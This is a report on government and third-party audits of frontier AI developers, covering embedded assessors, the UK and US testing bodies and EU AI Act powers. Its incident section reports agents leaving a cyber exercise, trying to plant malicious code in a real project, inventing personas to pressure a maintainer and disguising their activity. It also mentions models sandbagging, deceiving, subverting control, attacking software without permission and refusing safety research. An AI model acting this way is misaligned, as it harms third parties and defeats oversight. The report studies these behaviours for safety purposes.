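# Government and third-party audits of AI systems: prospects for the next few years

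## What is an audit of an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is an independent check of the system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria. The auditor examines evidence that the public cannot see and reports a finding that others can rely on. Companies in finance, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity routinely undergo such checks, but they are new in AI (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025). In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require them, with yearly audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the debate concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It focuses on a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks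 and models that escape their developers' control.

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet chosen requirements, and says that norms for them are "not yet well established". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed survey of the science, uses a definition closer to an accountant's: a formal review of whether an organisation complies with standards, policies and procedures, usually by an independent outsider. Campaigners and legislators often prefer the vaguer term "third-party assessment", which in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model. A developer can therefore claim to have had an audit whether it hired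 a firm to run one test for a week or opened its internal records for months.

### The parts of an audit

ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the standard definition from ISO 9000, an international vocabulary for quality management. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far something meets the audit criteria. ICAEW's *The five elements*, from the English professional body for accountants, sets out a similar scheme that accountants use. Together they give an audit five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, an independent examiner and a reported finding.

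The object of an audit is whatever the auditor examines, and the criteria are what the auditor judges it against. "Did the company test this model for cyberattack skills before release?" is a much better criterion than "Is this model safe?", which fails because two competent auditors could look at the same records and answer it differently. Criteria may come from a law or be written for a particular group of users, but under ICAEW's standard they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

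The stronger an audit's conclusion, the more evidence it needs. Accountants distinguish "reasonable" assurance from the weaker "limited" assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make a similar distinction for AI. It also requires auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, which the ISO definition does not. This requirement excludes some careful work, such as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which outside researchers scored companies' risk policies against a long list of criteria and published the results. They could not tell from the public policies whether anyone inside the companies followed them.

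Under ISO's definition, an independent auditor must at least have no responsibility for what it audits. Audits are first-party, second-party or third-party, depending on the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, a developer's own staff, or people working on its behalf, check another team's work for management. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the company, typically a customer, such as a bank that examines a model before buying access. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. ISO includes both private certification bodies and government agencies in this group. However, a government body that buys the model, such as a defence ministry, is a customer rather than a third party like a regulator.

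The last part of an audit is the finding. ICAEW requires the report to have at least one intended user other than the people responsible for what was examined, although a company's board can count as a separate user from its managers. Outsiders gain little from a report that only the board receives, so the form of publication matters in every audit law.

### Tests, certificates and inspections

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers might give the model a thousand programming problems, or ask it to break into a practice network, and record how often it succeeds. An auditor may use the result as evidence, but needs a criterion to judge it against. An audit can also involve verification, which Brundage and colleagues distinguish from evaluation and use to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's report of how much computing power it used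 for training.

In red-teaming, experts test a model by trying to make it misbehave, for instance by looking for phrasings that get it to give instructions it should refuse. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to do this since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, that may be because the model is strong or because the team had too little time.

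A certificate is a public statement that something meets a standard, usually based on an audit. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for information security. This certificate is relevant to whether someone could steal a model, but not to whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

Government inspectors differ from private auditors mainly in their powers. An inspector can have legal authority to demand documents or enter a building, while a private auditor depends on a contract or on a law that obliges the company to cooperate. The distinction is not sharp, because in a typology summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, either regulators or auditors may carry out a "regulatory inspection", which checks a system against the rules of the place where it operates.

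A company's own review can be thorough, and its staff know the system best, but the review gives a sceptic no reason to believe the result.

### A model, a product or a company

An AI audit can cover a model, a product built on it, or a company. This distinction goes back at least to *Auditing large language models* (2023), which calls the three types model, application and governance audits and argues that they give effective assurance only in combination. Model and application audits assess performance, while governance audits assess process.

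The model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights. The product is what people use, which combines the model with filters, instructions, search tools and perhaps permission to run code. The same model can be harmless in a homework helper and dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers. The filters can also hide much of the model's behavior, so a test of the product may reveal little about the model.

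Some of the worst failures would show up in neither. They can depend on who can copy the weights, whether a manager can overrule the safety team a week before launch, and what the company does with models it has not released. Developers use new models for their own research and coding, a practice called internal deployment, and a model that escapes oversight there can do harm without reaching a customer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error", and they want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making. This costs more and exposes more secrets than testing a model does, but it seems hard to avoid for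 the severe risks.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. US lawmakers use a cruder measure, the number of operations used to train the model. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many.

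A definition based on capability is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to choose the tests and keep running them. A definition based on the number of training operations is simpler to apply, but a developer with a more efficient training method could build a very strong model and stay below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged a similar problem when they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

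A safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in statutes, is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds and mitigations. The thresholds are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra precautions, and the mitigations range from restricting who can use a model to halting its development.

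These plans began as voluntary promises. In California, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must now write, publish and follow one. The plan must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

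### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether an AI developer did what its written framework, or the law, requires. An adequacy assessment assesses whether the framework would reduce the risk enough if the developer followed it. Homewood and colleagues draw the same distinction, but use the term compliance "reviews" when the company set the standard itself.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework, "Before we release any new model, we will test whether it can help with biological weapons." It then releases five models in a year.

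A test result concerns one of the five models. For example, the result might be that the model gave useful answers to 4 of 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses (these numbers are invented). A reader learns nothing from this result about the other four models, even though it sounds reassuring.

For the compliance finding, the auditor asks for the list of releases and the original test records, and compares the dates. All five tests took place before release, so the company kept its promise. The finding would be the same even if the model had answered 90 questions usefully, because the company promised only to test its models, not to hold any back.

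For the adequacy finding, the auditor looks at how the company tests and what it does with the results. Staff ran the test on the finished product, whose filters refuse most requests about pathogens. The score of 4 therefore measures the filters, and someone who steals the weights or finds a way past the filters may get far more help. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues list versions of a model with minimal safeguards among the things an auditor may need. The auditor also notices that the company set no score at which it would delay a release, that it does not treat a major update as a "new model", and that its researchers used each model internally for months before anyone ran the test. The auditor concludes that the framework is inadequate, even though the company followed it fully.

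No one in this example lied. In the opposite case, a company with an excellent framework might skip one test to meet a launch date and fail only on compliance.

Real frameworks contain weak promises. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic policy that says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it complies whether or not it asks anyone. They warn that audits against such wording could become box-ticking, and recommend that companies replace optional clauses with conditions of the form "if this happens, we will do that". An auditor can also report that a commitment is too vague to check, which is itself informative.

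Compliance is still easier to judge than adequacy, because its criteria are already written down. To judge adequacy, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that defines a yearly "compliance audit" separately from an "assessment" of adequacy, tries to set a criterion. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An assessor would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

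Small differences in wording also matter. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the federal bill covers assistance "that is not publicly available". A model that gives a beginner elementary help that isn't publicly available might fall under the bill but not the California law, so the developer in the example could need two different tests.

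Supporters of adequacy assessments sometimes avoid the word "audit". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate's article in the Washington Examiner, contrasts an audit of whether a lab "lived up to its word" with an "independent crash test" of its products. The crash test is a good analogy for assessing a model or product, but it leaves out the company. A crash test would not show, for example, that a manager can overrule the safety team.

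### The case for outside auditors

Outsiders mostly cannot check what developers claim about safety. Homewood and colleagues point out that many insiders cannot either, since directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know whether the people in charge of the developer's safety framework follow it. Publishing everything would be a poor remedy because attackers could use details of how a model might help build a weapon or how a company guards its weights. An auditor can read such material in confidence and publish the conclusion.

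Developers also have commercial reasons to judge themselves leniently, because they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release and lose money if they wait. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Their best evidence that outsiders help comes from tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those were tests of models rather than full audits, and several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out audits. I find the argument from incentives more persuasive than the track record, which is short.

 

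However, tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A mistaken pass may be worse than no audit, because it gives the company and everyone else a false sense of security. Accountants have long faced an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to check. In the weapons example, the auditor compared five pairs of dates, but someone who reads in a newspaper that the company "passed its safety audit" will assume the auditor checked much more.

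## What have private assessors been allowed to see inside AI companies?

For several years, AI companies showed outside groups little besides models they were about to release. By late 2026, a few of these groups were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could examine unreleased models and training records and question staff. The companies granted this access by contract rather than under any law, and the terms differ widely, even between assessors at the same company.

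### From testing a model to reviewing a company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 (2023), according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The testers usually looked for one kind of danger, such as hacking skill or help with laboratory work. By default OpenAI gave them a model ready for the public, and it gave them more access when it thought a test required this. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, testers in cybersecurity and biology got versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A tester who reads it may notice that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

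Two private groups, METR and Apollo Research, often do this work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what frontier models can do, and Apollo specialises in models that deceive their developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that both groups tested o3 before its release. Such tests continue alongside the newer arrangements. Apollo checked GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

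The contracts for these tests let OpenAI decide whether the results could be published. According to excerpts the company released in November 2025, testers must get written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI described its review as a check for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo did publish reports. But the terms would also have allowed OpenAI to block a report simply because it disliked it.

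In late 2025, METR announced a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time (METR, 2025). At first this mostly meant reading documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

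A document review can find faults. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also wrote a second review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report.

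METR then tried the approach with several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This pilot is the best public evidence of what Google and Meta let assessors see. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, did not take part.

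### Anthropic and METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees now have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

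Unlike testers, people with this kind of access can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity group, as an evaluator.

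### OpenAI and its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise of "employee level" access, but the access that followed was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behavior, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

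*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI and the assessors on what each group will do. Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to catch a model that deceives people or cheats at its work. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Apollo will examine four claims, including one that no model has tried to subvert its developers' control while in use inside OpenAI.

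| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices, with no fixed end | Similar to an employee's | Own reports, after narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert control, over four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, after redactions |
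| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run | Saved copies of the model and records from that run | Own findings, after redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

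*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's team has six people. OpenAI limits what the team can examine and how long it can stay. Six METR staff work at Anthropic.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions of access. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members, can screen them for conflicts of interest and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce wrote that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

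The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will see at least one. If that model turned out to deceive its users, the public report could not mention it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so some people outside the company's management would know. That is useful, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether internal deployment is safe.

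Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way, according to Mowshowitz. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning from a monitoring system, for example, Apollo would have to find the record or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers at least know that information is missing.

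OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix a problem before anyone describes it in public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a newly found way around a safeguard, since criminals could use it, but is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise.

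Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Both judgements seem fair. The terms are clearly better than in the 2025 contracts, since OpenAI is no longer allowed to ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable.

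### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The pilots at OpenAI have not yet produced results, but METR has published a long assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, a developer's abilities could grow faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for the danger of AI accelerating AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

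METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting two months before the company announced their employee-like access. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

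METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Bot Mutiny reported these estimates of how much faster the index had risen since October 2025:

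- 1.9 times in METR's main analysis, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8
- between 1.1 and 2.9 times when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis
- 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers

METR offered two possible explanations for the last figure. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can be fairly confident from the public numbers alone that progress sped up, but much less confident that it doubled or that AI was the cause.

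METR had more evidence than these numbers, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the case for them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily have settled the matter.

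#### The August report and the threshold

METR also compared its findings with a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

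In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by that date, and found that the August report understated the acceleration. The numerical difference is small, but it has a large practical effect because the threshold is two.

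In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published both documents on 5 November. The next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed it, and on 10 November the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

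The dates do not establish that METR forced the admission. Anthropic had already conceded most of the point before METR published. It had presumably read METR's draft by then, since it had to decide what to redact, so the draft may have influenced the first filing too. The company also had newer models to consider and, because it was about to sell shares, legal reasons to disclose bad news promptly, and any of these could have been enough to prompt the admission.

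METR's contribution is clearer in the comparison of the two August reports. Its staff read the private version and told the public that the published one gave a more reassuring impression, which nobody could have found from the published version alone.

### How close are these arrangements to audits?

An audit needs something to examine, criteria, evidence, an independent examiner and a reported finding. The new arrangements are strongest on evidence. METR saw data at Anthropic that someone testing only the finished model would not see, and Apollo can examine training as well as its results.

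Private assessments have had a broad scope at Anthropic and a narrow one at OpenAI. Even a thorough assessment of one training run cannot show what happened in the others or whether the company follows its safety framework as a whole. The same limit applies to Transluce's six weeks of work with a selection of alignment tests.

These assessments often lack criteria for judging the evidence. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is a measurement, so it is closer to an evaluation than to an audit. Its review of the August report is much more like an audit, because METR could compare the evidence with a threshold that Anthropic had written down in advance. Apollo's four claims could serve the same purpose if it reports plainly whether the evidence supports each one. Goodfire's work is more like consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

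The assessors also differ in their independence. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for this work, but Accenture does. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. As a customer, Accenture is a second party rather than a third party. The contract is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

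The most serious criticism concerns power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies (as METR has disclosed), and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. That episode is some evidence that the ties do not silence METR, but the concern about authority remains. METR could publish an unwelcome finding because Anthropic had agreed to let it, and Anthropic could refuse next time.

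#### Who decides what to hide?

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic argues that malicious people could use parts of its safety work, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's assessment were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. Withholding this information serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it may also serve safety. If rapid acceleration is dangerous, a public account of how Anthropic achieved it could make the danger worse.

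Outside assessors are also another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had mistakenly exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

The company under review decides what counts as sensitive. Almost any detail about the speed of research could help a competitor, so Anthropic could give the same explanation for redacting an embarrassing fact as for redacting a dangerous one, and readers could not tell which it had removed. The assessor's right to disclose that redactions affected its findings is a safeguard, since a company that hides too much will look bad. But this right protects readers only if the assessor is willing to use it against a company whose permission it needs for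 the next assessment.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them.

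## What can governments inspect themselves?

The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison can see a bank's records without the bank's consent. Among Western public bodies that test frontier models, only the European Commission has a similar right over AI developers, and only since 2 August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models for longer, but they see only what developers agree to show them.

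### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as a research organisation inside what is now its science and technology department. AISI is not a regulator. No law requires a developer to give it a model, and it cannot delay a release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

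The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024, the US Congress set aside $10 million for the predecessor of CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

Much of AISI's testing concerns hacking. It builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, and records how far a model gets when it tries to break in. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to carry out one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. Other teams test whether models help with dangerous biology or chemistry, how well they persuade people, and how easily someone can get past their safeguards.

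AISI also tests whether models work against their users. In one experiment, it had four frontier models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It confirmed no such attempts, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research. Since then, an AISI team has begun attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their models. This comes closer to examining a company than most of AISI's work does.

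AISI publishes many of its results, including unwelcome ones. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer that disliked such a report could withhold its next model, and AISI would have no legal remedy. This matters less for models whose weights anyone can download, such as the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because AISI can test those without the developer's permission.

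### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, one of AISI's own tests put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to find protected data in a cyber range. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. Staff left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and they switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the most each model could do.

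In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because a person was vigilant.

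The incident illustrates a tester's responsibilities to other people. The unsanctioned behavior began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But nobody had set up monitoring of the agents during the test, and AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

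A tester also has to give the model a task that works. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the limits of the exercise. Such a mistake can cause bad behavior and makes that behavior harder to interpret. It doesn't fully explain what happened, since some agents went outside those limits even with correct instructions. AISI still cannot say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

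AISI did much better on disclosure. It notified GitHub, where most of the incident happened, and contacted others who were affected. The story was public by 6 August (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI also planned to have METR review the incident. This is sensible because a tester that investigates itself has the same conflict of interest as a developer that does.

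AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring that can block an agent. Private auditors will need similar rules because they will often have to test models with the safeguards off, and a mistake could harm people who never agreed to take part.

### CAISI and the voluntary American framework

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US Commerce Department agency that mostly writes technical standards. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

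CAISI's position is weak. By late July it had lost two of its best-known people, Chris Fall and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An early draft of a federal AI law would have authorised $100 million a year for its work and let it pay technical experts more than the usual civil-service rates. The version that reached the House in July does not mention CAISI and gives the work to a new office in the Commerce Department, without authorising money for it.

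President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing. A developer may give the federal government access to a "covered frontier model" for 30 days before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered.

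The order does not require a developer to take part or wait for approval. If officials find a problem, they can raise it with the company in confidence. They can also use the 30 days to prepare government systems for the new model. EY notes that a mandatory review would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for companies that sell to it.

This arrangement makes the government's independence less clear. An intelligence agency has uses for a model that is good at hacking, so it may be a customer rather than a third party. The NSA may still be the best qualified to judge how dangerous such a model is, but its interest in the model could differ from the public's.

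The US government has stronger powers, but they don't let it inspect models. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. The developer could still decline to let officials test its next model.

#### The objection to secrecy

The administration gave the details of the voluntary framework to the largest companies but not to the public. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to release it, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and favour large developers over small and open-source ones. They also said that Congress needed to see the framework because lawmakers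 were writing their own rules for frontier AI.

The letter accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality. That seems right, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the criteria, the kinds of risk it tests for, and what happens when a model does badly. If it doesn't, a developer can announce that the government has reviewed its model, and nobody outside can tell what the review involved.

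### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's press release of 31 July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers must address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

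The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current text. The Commission can:

1. require a developer to hand over documents and other information
2. evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so
3. request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model
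4. fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A developer can be liable for the fine if it refuses a demand from the Commission, even where the text says only that the Commission may "request" something, as it often does. It can also be liable if it supplies false or incomplete information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

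Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, evaluators may get access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They may receive every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. OpenAI, by contrast, decides whether Transluce may see anything beyond the agreed material.

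The same rules require the Commission to check for conflicts of interest when it chooses an outside expert. It must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, managers, staff or resources. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if initial evidence points to a breach of the Act.

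#### Limits of these powers

These powers are designed for investigations rather than yearly audits. The Commission may evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a danger.

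The articles on these powers do not mention a right to search a developer's offices or interview its staff. An auditor may need interviews to learn things that were never written down, such as whether a manager overruled the safety team. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. The Commission can ask about such things in writing, but the company's lawyers can help write the answer.

The Act also gives developers more time to comply for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. They generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Newer frontier models do not get this extension.

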